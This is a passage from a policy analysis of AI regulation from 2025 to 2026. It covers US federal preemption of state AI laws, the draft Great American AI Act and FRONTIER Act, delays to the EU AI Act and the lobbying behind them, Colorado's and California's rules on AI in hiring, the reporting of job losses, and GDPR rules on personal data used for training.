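President Trump then tried to reach the same goal without Congress. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered "onerous". States with laws on that list became ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme.

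Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado legislators replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before any judge had ruled on court challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The original act would have required companies to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had already voiced doubts about the original act when he signed it.

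The administration also opposed a Utah bill on the most advanced models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed that large developers publish safety plans, and child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved his bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The timing suggests that the letter influenced the senators, although they may have had other objections. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one.

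On 20 March the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the framework would have Congress override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but let states keep general laws on children and consumers, zoning rules and rules for their own use of AI. The White House also asked for some federal protections, such as one against unauthorised copies of a person's voice. It opposed a new federal AI regulator and left the dispute over copyright and AI training to the courts.

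Blackburn, who had defeated the moratorium, proposed a bill that combined preemption with protections for children, creators and conservative speech. Her change of position suggests that some Republicans had objected less to preemption itself than to getting nothing in return for it.

In July the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

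### The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft that followed the congressional aides' trip to Austin. It would have imposed binding duties on developers and overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still have regulated the use of AI.

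The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office and on an FAQ from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

| State rules | Effect of the draft | What the draft would add |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk laws in California, New York and Illinois | Overridden, or "federalized" in the FAQ's term | Safety plans, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection |
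| California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data | Overridden | A pilot template for documenting models and their data |
| Part of California's SB 942, on watermarks in AI-generated content | Overridden | Support for tools that detect such content |
| Rules on using or deploying AI, for example in hiring | Kept | No equivalent |
| General laws and the right to sue under common law | Kept | No equivalent |

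The draft would therefore have replaced the state laws on catastrophes with similar or stricter duties, but it would have put little in place of the two California rules on training data and watermarks. Both rules concern present harms. Publishers and artists want to know what developers copied, and watermarks help people recognise deepfakes.

The line between development and use also leaves a gap in the hiring example. A state could still punish the retailer for rejecting women unfairly and regulate the software firm's tool, but it probably could not require the model's developer to test for bias during training. No federal duty would require such testing either, because the draft's safety duties concerned only catastrophes, with the same thresholds as California's law.

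The federal duties would have gone further than any state's. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor every six months. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company follows its plan, but the federal auditors would also have judged whether the plan reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a vague plan could have failed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, would have granted auditors' licences and could have revoked them. However, nobody could have sued an auditor over losses from a model it had approved, which would have removed one incentive to be thorough.

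Fines would have reached $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, ten times the largest fine in New York or Illinois. Incident reports would have been due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. State attorneys general could have received the confidential reports and sued to stop violations.

The preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the disclosure and audit duties would have expired with it. This would have given both sides a reason to negotiate again, since the industry would lose its protection from state laws and safety groups would lose the audits.

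The draft's title on jobs dealt mostly with measuring job losses, through new surveys, forecasts and studies. One clause would have required employers that already have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff to state whether AI was a substantial factor and to estimate the share of the losses it caused.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

Sam Altman was visiting members of Congress with OpenAI's federal blueprint the day before the draft came out. The company called its approach "reverse federalism", in which the states write rules first and Congress bases the national law on those rules, including Illinois's requirement for outside audits. Trahan's office described the draft as "cooperative federalism", in which the federal government sets a standard and the states help enforce it, as under the Clean Air Act.

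Under reverse federalism, a developer would keep roughly the duties it already had in the strictest states, and those duties would apply nationwide. OpenAI's March 2025 requests would instead have left developers with fewer duties than the states were planning, and the moratorium would have removed duties without adding any.

The change made commercial sense by June 2026. One person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that "states are getting out ahead of the federal preemption" and that companies were growing impatient. OpenAI already had to comply with California's law and would soon have to comply with New York's, so a federal law that copied them would cost it little extra. If Congress also barred states from going further, the federal law would protect the company from new and stricter laws in other states. The phrase "building on" state laws leaves open whether states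 may go further afterwards, which is what the states and the industry disagree about most. Trahan's comparison to the Clean Air Act has the same weakness, since that act generally lets states set stricter limits for factories and power plants, while her draft would not have let them do so for AI models.

### What different state rules cost

The main argument for one law is the cost of following different rules in every state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, made this case at a debate in Washington on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said that states might define AI products differently, that small businesses would pay the most, and that some services could therefore withdraw from states where compliance is difficult. He cited online safety laws that require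 companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do so.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Some $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects if businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate therefore depends on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output. It does not measure what companies spend to comply with state laws, or how much less they would spend under a federal one.

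The same analysis counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted. Counts like this exaggerate the burden on any one company, because most bills fail and many of the rest apply only to particular uses. The catastrophic-risk laws are also very similar. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and passes Illinois's audit has done most of what California and New York require, though it still has to deal with three regulators that may interpret the rules differently. Butler argues that there is no evidence that AI companies can't comply with existing laws.

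The cost of conflicting rules is probably more serious for businesses that sell AI products directly to the public, as Schruers's example suggests. But the draft would have done little for them, because it would have left states in charge of how companies use and deploy AI. The state laws on catastrophic risk that it would have overridden mostly apply to companies far too large to count as small businesses. A law broad enough to solve the problem Schruers described would have to override the state rules on children and consumers that even the White House framework left in place.

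### Attorneys general, unions and safety groups

Two trade groups, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to its preemption clause, as did the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

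On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to remove the clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. The legislators warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". They were less concerned about the laws the sponsors had named than about later lawsuits. A company could argue, for example, that a state rule on chatbots for children actually regulates how the chatbot is trained. The words "specifically regulating the development" would limit that argument, but judges would decide by how much.

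Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but did not think it justified overriding the states. Both groups opposed the draft even though it addressed the dangers they care about most. Three years is a long time for rules on a technology that changes so fast, and states could not fill any gaps in the meantime.

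State attorneys general stood to lose more than most from preemption, because they enforce state law. Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue over the executive order. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, had opposed efforts by another agency, the Federal Communications Commission, to override state AI laws. The draft offered attorneys general a share in enforcing the federal rules. In September a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress for full authority to enforce federal AI protections, while also asking it to ban preemption of state laws.

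### The FRONTIER Act and the midterm elections

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that most of the rest of the draft became eleven separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their rules for companies that use AI, their protections for minors and their general laws. California's rule on training data, which does not concern catastrophic risks, would probably survive.

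The Act would give the government a new power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could issue an order before any hearing, but would have to justify it if the developer asked for one. Anthropic's October draft would require a judge's agreement before the government could halt a model.

ARI welcomed some of the changes but objected that preemption would start at once, while a market of licensed auditors would take years to develop. It also objected that preemption had no expiry date, so states could regain their powers only if Congress passed another law. ARI still considered a narrower permanent clause a large concession.

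In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, calls a broad federal override of state AI laws unlikely, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee that handles most AI bills, has opposed a comprehensive federal law that overrides state laws. The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's original AI Act.

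On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act's preemption to a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. It may be hard to tell which state laws are more protective. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours but no outside audits, so its law would be stricter on reporting but weaker on audits than a federal law with audits and a 15-day deadline. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare whole laws or individual duties.

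Commentators disagree about the chances of any such bill. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, in the first months of 2027. The Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. But President Trump can veto a bill, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* notes that his administration has opposed binding safety mandates. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) adds that his executive order and its litigation task force remain in effect. The Justice Department can therefore keep suing states while Congress debates.

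The industry has become more flexible about the method, at least in public. Schruers said in the December debate that "preemption for its own sake" was not the objective and that he wanted a consistent national approach. In the same debate, Butler accepted that a federal law could provide consistency if it matched the strongest state protections. Trahan may have to proceed without her Republican partner, Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had not agreed to her changes by 1 December.

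## Jobs, hiring and automated decisions

The federal drafts of 2026 would have left American states free to regulate how employers use AI. But by then Colorado and California had weakened their rules, and the EU was postponing its own.

AI can harm people at work in two ways. A tool that ranks applicants can treat a woman unfairly even though the employer still hires someone. An employer can also buy software to do the work instead of hiring anyone. Lawmakers have written legal duties to prevent unfair decisions, but on job loss they have mostly asked for studies and reports.

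The table covers three of the main rules on unfair decisions. The EU kept its duties but moved the date, while Colorado and California cut theirs.

| Place | Early version | Present version | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act of 2024: risk management, data checks and human oversight for hiring software | Same duties, but software already on sale is exempt until its design changes significantly | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 |
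| Colorado | Act of 2024: duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, with impact assessments | Notice, record-keeping and human review | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
| California | Privacy agency's draft of 2023: tools that make a decision or help a person make one | Tools that replace human judgment, or nearly do | 1 January 2027 |

### Who asked for the European delay

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties cover both hiring tools and software for monitoring staff, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026). Companies were originally due to meet these duties from August 2026.

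A year before that date, European companies asked the Commission to wait. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) reported on 3 July that representatives of more than 45 organisations had signed an open letter. The letter, published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by General Catalyst, called for a two-year "clock-stop" for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. As in the hiring example, the signatories included model developers (Mistral and Black Forest Labs), a seller of personnel software (Personio) and large employers such as Carrefour, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz.

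The Commission refused at first. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the next day, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) quotes more precise requests submitted that autumn. Two trade associations, CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE, wanted the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after the technical standards were ready. Meta, the only individual developer quoted on this point, went further and wanted to "first pause the implementation and enforcement" of the Act so that lawmakers could reform it.

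On 19 November, less than five months after Regnier's refusal, the Commission proposed a delay. It blamed slow implementation by national governments and said companies needed time to adapt to complex rules, Euronews reported. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives similar reasons, stating that the standards were late, that many governments had not set up their supervisory authorities, and that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

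Because the standards were missing, software firms could not know which tests for accuracy and bias would satisfy an inspector. The Commission would have faced this problem even without lobbying, but it could have responded differently, for example by keeping the date and writing "common specifications", the Act's substitute for missing standards. The companies' requests came before the proposal and resemble it, but the evidence does not show that they caused it.

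The evidence for lobbying influence is stronger on a smaller point, how the start date was set. The Commission's draft would have applied the duties for hiring software six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. In January 2026 CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) called this mechanism "complex and arbitrary" and asked for a fixed start on the latest possible date. AFME, the financial markets association, made the same request in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted to keep the link to the standards. In March the Council and Parliament's committees both chose the fixed date.

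This passes the first three parts of the four-part test, since there are dated requests, an earlier draft and a matching change. The fourth is harder to pass because governments and members of Parliament needed an agreement before August 2026, and a fixed date was simple to agree on. The fixed date also stops the Commission from starting the duties early, which suits companies, or postponing them further, which suits workers.

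A transitional rule can extend the delay for tools already on the market. If a software firm starts selling a CV-ranking tool before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Employers' own duties are also postponed until December 2027. *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, an analysis by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says these include human oversight and advance notice to employees and their representatives.

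The European Commission estimated that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, and that softening the duty on staff's AI literacy would save €223 million. There was no impact assessment, so there was no estimate of what the delay would cost job applicants.

### What else the Digital Omnibus changed

Trade unions opposed the delay from the start. The European Trade Union Confederation's statement *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* called the wider digital package the largest rollback of digital rights in EU history. During the last trilogue talks, industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) told Parliament's negotiator Arba Kokalari that several proposals would weaken protection for workers. The federation represents seven million workers in mining, manufacturing and energy.

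One dispute concerned AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. In a joint statement published by BSA, industry groups supported a plan to take a whole group of these products out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The negotiators took out only machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. In *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections*, published by the Estonian Trade Union Confederation, unions warned that systems could escape minimum safeguards in the meantime.

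The associations did not get everything they wanted either. CCIA Europe (2026) called the delay "the bare minimum" and complained about the return of a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to abolish. Under this duty, a software firm that decides its hiring tool is not high-risk must still enter the tool in an EU database, though with less information than before.

Another amendment, which Google and the Information Technology Industry Council had asked for, could help job applicants. Under strict conditions, the original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to other systems and models, and to deployers. A developer can therefore test whether its model ranks applicants from ethnic minorities lower. But nobody has to run such a test. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl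 suspect that companies mainly want more sensitive data. The negotiators limited that risk by keeping the condition that the processing must be "strictly necessary".

### A European law on algorithmic management

Much of the software that manages workers falls outside all the existing rules. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that the AI Act, EU data protection law and a directive on platform work, such as food delivery, each protect some workers but do not cover every tool in an ordinary workplace. A warehouse's scheduling program could handle personal data lawfully and still set targets nobody can meet. They cite a survey in which nearly half of EU employers distrusted AI for staffing decisions, although 42% already used it.

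In December 2025 the European Parliament prepared to vote on a report asking the Commission to propose a law on AI at work. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament's INL on AI at work* (2025), issued with employers' groups, urged members to reject the legislative part. It argued that the EU already had a "comprehensive regulatory framework governing AI in employment" and listed the AI Act as part of it. Yet DIGITALEUROPE had just asked the Commission to delay the part of the Act that protects workers and applicants, so its argument that existing law is enough is weak.

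Parliament adopted a resolution asking for stronger safeguards, but it does not bind employers, as Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026) notes. The Commission then consulted employers and unions on a Quality Jobs Act between July and September 2026. industriAll Europe and other unions want the act to keep humans in command of AI systems, make them transparent and give workers bargaining rights. At the end of November, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped the proposal, with a chapter on algorithmic management, would be adopted in early December.

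### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado tried to make companies look for unfairness before anyone complained. Its 2024 act would have required both the software firm and the retailer in the hiring example to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The retailer would also have had to manage the tool's risks and assess its effects.

No company had to comply with the Colorado AI Act before it was replaced. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that after the court challenge, the attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the act while its replacement was pending. Governor Polis signed the replacement in May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law beyond 1 January 2027.

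Colorado's new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people, including job applicants and employees. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also no longer requires impact assessments. Companies must instead give notice, keep records and provide for human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). The attorney general must write the detailed disclosure rules by the day the law takes effect (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*).

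Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the retailer, and the tool puts forward 30 men and 20 women. The women's success rate is two-thirds of the men's, and American agencies have since 1978 treated anything below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. The retailer can find this gap in its own records within minutes, but each of the 80 rejected women sees only her own rejection, and a human reviewer looking at one CV may find nothing wrong. The 2024 act would have made the retailer look for the pattern, while the new law depends more on applicants to challenge individual decisions. Ordinary laws against discrimination still apply, but someone has to discover the pattern before using them.

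Critics of the 2024 act complained about its broad scope, its uncertain requirements and the burden on Colorado businesses that adopt AI, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). These are mainly deployers' concerns. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a bipartisan legislative committee recommended the changes. It also lists the EU's delay among the pressures that led to the committee, but EU negotiators agreed on the delay only a week before Polis signed the new law. The Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws is a more plausible influence because it began months earlier.

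### California's privacy agency and the veto of SB 7

California's rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law. Its first draft, in November 2023, covered any system that used personal information to make a decision or to "facilitate" one made by a person. The draft would have given job applicants and employees the right to information about these systems and, in many cases, the right to opt out of them. It also covered the profiling of staff, students and people in public places.

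The formal proposal of November 2024 would have covered a system only if its output was a key factor in a person's decision. The final text, which the agency's board adopted in July 2025, covers only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. A company falls outside the rules if someone who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

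The first draft would have covered the retailer's ranking tool however carefully its recruiters worked. The final rules cover it if the recruiters simply invite the top five applicants, but not if they read the CVs and make up their own minds. This improves on the first draft by giving the retailer a reason to have people review the rankings properly, but the applicant cannot see what the recruiters did. Even if the rules apply, the retailer does not have to let her opt out if the tool only assesses her ability to do the job, works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

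Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had attacked the earlier drafts as costly and beyond the agency's powers, and some legislators agreed. In April 2025 Governor Newsom wrote to the agency urging it to limit the burden of the rules. The board narrowed them in May, over objections from unions and privacy groups. As with New York's RAISE Act, the governor's wishes are a documented cause of the change, and the lobbying may have worked largely through him.

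Unions then tried legislation. The California Federation of Labor Unions backed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which passed the legislature in September 2025. The bill would have required employers to tell workers in writing before using automated systems for employment decisions. It would also have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone, and required a person to review the evidence.

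Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October. He shared the concern about misuse but objected that the bill would impose unfocused notice requirements on businesses using even innocuous tools, without directly addressing employers' misuse of them. He also wanted to see first how well the privacy agency's new rules worked. His point about timing was reasonable, but six months earlier he had pressed the agency to make those rules lighter. When he vetoed SB 1047 the previous year, he criticised it for ignoring whether a system made critical decisions. SB 7 did cover such decisions, but he found it too broad as well.

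The lobbies in these disputes differ from those in fights over frontier models. Employers' groups and business software firms have the most to lose from hiring rules because they would have to carry them out, while model developers are less exposed. In 2024 OpenAI even suggested that California regulate bias in hiring instead of catastrophic risk, though two years earlier it had asked the EU to keep tools for writing job descriptions off the high-risk list. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl conclude that insurers were the decisive lobby on a related proposal to loosen the EU's data protection rule against fully automated decisions. Among model developers, xAI, which sued in Colorado, and Meta, which asked for a pause of the whole AI Act, are exceptions.

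### Reporting job losses

American measures on job loss from AI mostly require employers to report it. Since 2025 New York has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed to it. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would make large companies report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had dismissed, hired or decided not to replace because of AI. The federal draft of June 2026 would have added a similar question to layoff notices. None of these measures requires a company to keep, retrain or compensate anyone.

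Collecting data first is defensible because the causes of job losses are hard to separate. If a retailer with falling sales buys a hiring tool and dismisses ten recruiters, its managers may not know how many would have lost their jobs without it. They may also prefer to blame weak demand when talking to staff and credit AI when talking to investors. The Commission's 2026 employment report, summarised in The Brussels Times' *Minimum wages rise across EU, but energy shock threatens future growth*, warns that AI could reduce demand for workers in some entry-level and routine jobs. It also forecasts about 440,000 fewer new jobs in 2026 because of an energy shock, which could easily hide a smaller effect of AI.

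Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that people who work on AI safety should give job loss much more attention. They cite research on online labour markets that found 21% fewer posts for writing and coding jobs after ChatGPT appeared, and 17% fewer for image creation after image generators appeared. They believe that AI will mainly benefit skilled workers and the owners of capital, and that people who no longer contribute work to the economy may also lose influence over society.

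They argue against focusing only on catastrophes, since disasters can build up slowly. They draw on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes a sudden catastrophe, such as an AI takeover, from smaller harms that accumulate until they destabilise society. On this view, mass unemployment could count as a catastrophic risk alongside loss of control over AI. They add that people judge distant catastrophes poorly, so policy should not rest on those judgments alone.

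The slow route is possible, but the paper offers little evidence of how likely it is. Freelance job posts can fall while total employment rises, and fewer posts for one kind of work do not show that the freelancers found nothing else. Hazra and colleagues describe the strongest objection, that earlier waves of automation eventually created new occupations, but do not answer it. A good answer would be that new occupations can take longer to appear than a displaced worker's career lasts. It also matters whether AI can do the new work too, which earlier machines rarely could.

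Even if safety policy gave jobs more weight, lawmakers would still have to decide what to require and from whom. A developer can test before release whether its model helps someone build a weapon, but not how many clerks will lose their jobs, because that depends on thousands of employers and their customers. So Hazra and colleagues ask governments for better unemployment insurance, retraining and a stronger safety net. They also want developers to disclose their training data and pay royalties to the people whose work they used. Only the disclosure and royalty requirements would bind developers, and they would mostly help creative workers.

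Unions have sometimes obtained firmer limits through contracts than through laws. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood's screenwriters won an agreement that studios may not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or force writers to use AI. Aloisi and De Stefano want the Quality Jobs Act to support such bargaining, so that workers can influence which systems their employer chooses and how they are designed before they are installed. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to be conclusive, and consultation helps only people who already work there, since applicants rejected by the ranking tool have no union in that workplace to bargain for them.

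## Personal data and copyrighted works used in training

Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text and images, most of which other people made or appear in. Data protection law gives people rights over information about them, and copyright gives authors and publishers rights over their works. Both can apply to a Facebook post about a holiday. European privacy regulators accepted the developers' main legal argument, with conditions, before the companies asked lawmakers to write it into law. On copyright, the companies faced opponents who also had money and lawyers.

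### Training as a "legitimate interest"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation use personal data only on one of six legal grounds. Consent is the best known, but a developer can't realistically ask everyone whose name appears on the public web. Developers therefore rely on "legitimate interests", which allows them to use data without consent if they have a good enough reason and people's rights do not outweigh that reason.

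In September 2024 the Irish regulator, which supervises many of the large technology companies, asked how this ground applies to AI. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It confirmed that the law does not rank consent above the other grounds. A developer can rely on legitimate interests if it passes three steps:

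1. Its interest is lawful, clearly described and real. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. It needs the data. A developer that could reach the same goal with a model trained without personal data fails this step, and the amount of data must be proportionate.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own. Regulators consider what people could reasonably expect, which depends on such things as whether the data was public and whether they had any relationship with the company.

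Suppose a woman wrote a public Facebook post in 2014 about losing her job, and Meta wants to use it to train a chatbot. Meta's interest in doing so is clear enough. Necessity is harder to judge, because the model would hardly change without her post but could not exist without millions like it. The third step weighs Meta's interest against hers. It helps Meta that she posted publicly, but she could not have expected a chatbot to learn from the post. Extra safeguards would help Meta's case, though the European Data Protection Board does not count measures the GDPR already requires. If she had mentioned an illness, Meta would also need an exemption from the stricter rules on sensitive data.

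The board also considered unlawfully trained models. If such a model still contains personal data, a company that uses it, such as the software firm in the hiring example, should make an appropriate check that the developer obtained the data lawfully. If the developer has made the model anonymous, so that the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation. A regulator can still punish the original training, but the developer may keep the model.

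### Meta and Europeans' public posts

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. The regulator raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. After the European Data Protection Board issued its opinion, Meta submitted a revised plan to start training on 27 May 2025. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta made, including a simpler objection form, a longer notice period, and filters on the training data and the model's output. The regulator did not formally approve the plan, but it asked Meta for a report, due that October, on how well the safeguards worked.

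A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked a Cologne court to stop Meta from training AI on EU user content. The court refused on 23 May. It found that Meta had a legitimate purpose it could not achieve by less intrusive means, and noted Meta's promise to filter out names, phone numbers and account details, according to European Newsroom's *Meta to use EU user content for AI training*. The law firm Freshfields (2025) finds the ruling convincing but points out that the court applied the standards of injunction proceedings, so other courts could still decide differently after a full trial.

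The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, wanted Meta to ask for consent. It argued that Meta recognised objections only if users made them before training started, and that Meta could hardly recall a model once it had published the weights. The second argument is stronger, because deleting a post from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The objection form also helps mainly people with accounts, since someone whose friend posted a story about her may never have received a notice.

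### The data part of the Digital Omnibus

By late 2025, therefore, developers could already train on personal data without consent, but each had to justify its own case, and regulators could disagree. The Commission proposed to change that in the data part of the Digital Omnibus, which it published in November 2025 and which moves separately from the AI part that is now law. It suggested three changes to the GDPR that matter for training:

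- A new Article 88c would name developing and operating AI as something a company may pursue under legitimate interests. People would get an unconditional right to object.
- A new exemption would cover sensitive data that ends up in training sets despite efforts to avoid it. The developer would have to remove the data, or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's answers.
- Data would no longer count as personal for a company that could not reasonably identify the people in it.

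Under the third change, if the retailer in the hiring example had replaced the names on 10,000 CVs with numbers, kept the key and given the CVs to a developer, the developer could have trained on them without the GDPR applying.

Trade associations had asked for much of this. In requests collected by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, CCIA wanted the law to confirm legitimate interests as a ground for training, "moving beyond the non-binding EDPB opinion". DIGITALEUROPE made a similar request and also wanted the narrower definition of personal data, as did Microsoft's German branch. Dot Europe, another industry association, told the Danish government that models needed sensitive data to be accurate and fair. The two campaign groups write that almost every technology company lobbied on training, but they quote only associations on that subject.

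The proposal closely matches the requests. However, the regulators' opinion already leaned toward the same position, and two reports on European competitiveness, by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, had put pressure on the Commission to help AI companies. Lobbying probably contributed to Article 88c, but the Commission had enough other reasons to propose it.

The match is weaker on another clause than the campaigners suggest. In August 2025, Google asked the German government to let companies refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission proposed letting them refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Both changes would weaken the same right, which dismissed Uber and Ola drivers have used to get information about their work. But the German government had lobbied for the Commission's version.

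Governments in the Council rejected the new definition of personal data early but took longer to settle the clause on training. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the rejection in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

| Date | Text | What happened to the training clause |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Commission's proposal | New Article 88c, with an unconditional right to object |
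| February 2026 | First compromise, under Cyprus's presidency | Kept |
| April to May 2026 | Later compromises, under Cyprus | Governments opposed the article, and the presidency moved it to a recital |
| September 2026 | New draft, under Ireland's presidency | Restored as Article 88 bis |
| 21 October 2026 | Council's negotiating position | Kept, with only the ordinary right to object |

The article had appeared defeated in April, when Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described governments as explicitly opposing it. The EU's data protection authorities had been less strict in February, accepting the article if lawmakers added safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). noyb points out that Ireland, which revived the article, hosts the European headquarters of most American and Chinese AI companies. This gives Ireland an interest in the outcome, but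 a large majority of other governments also had to agree.

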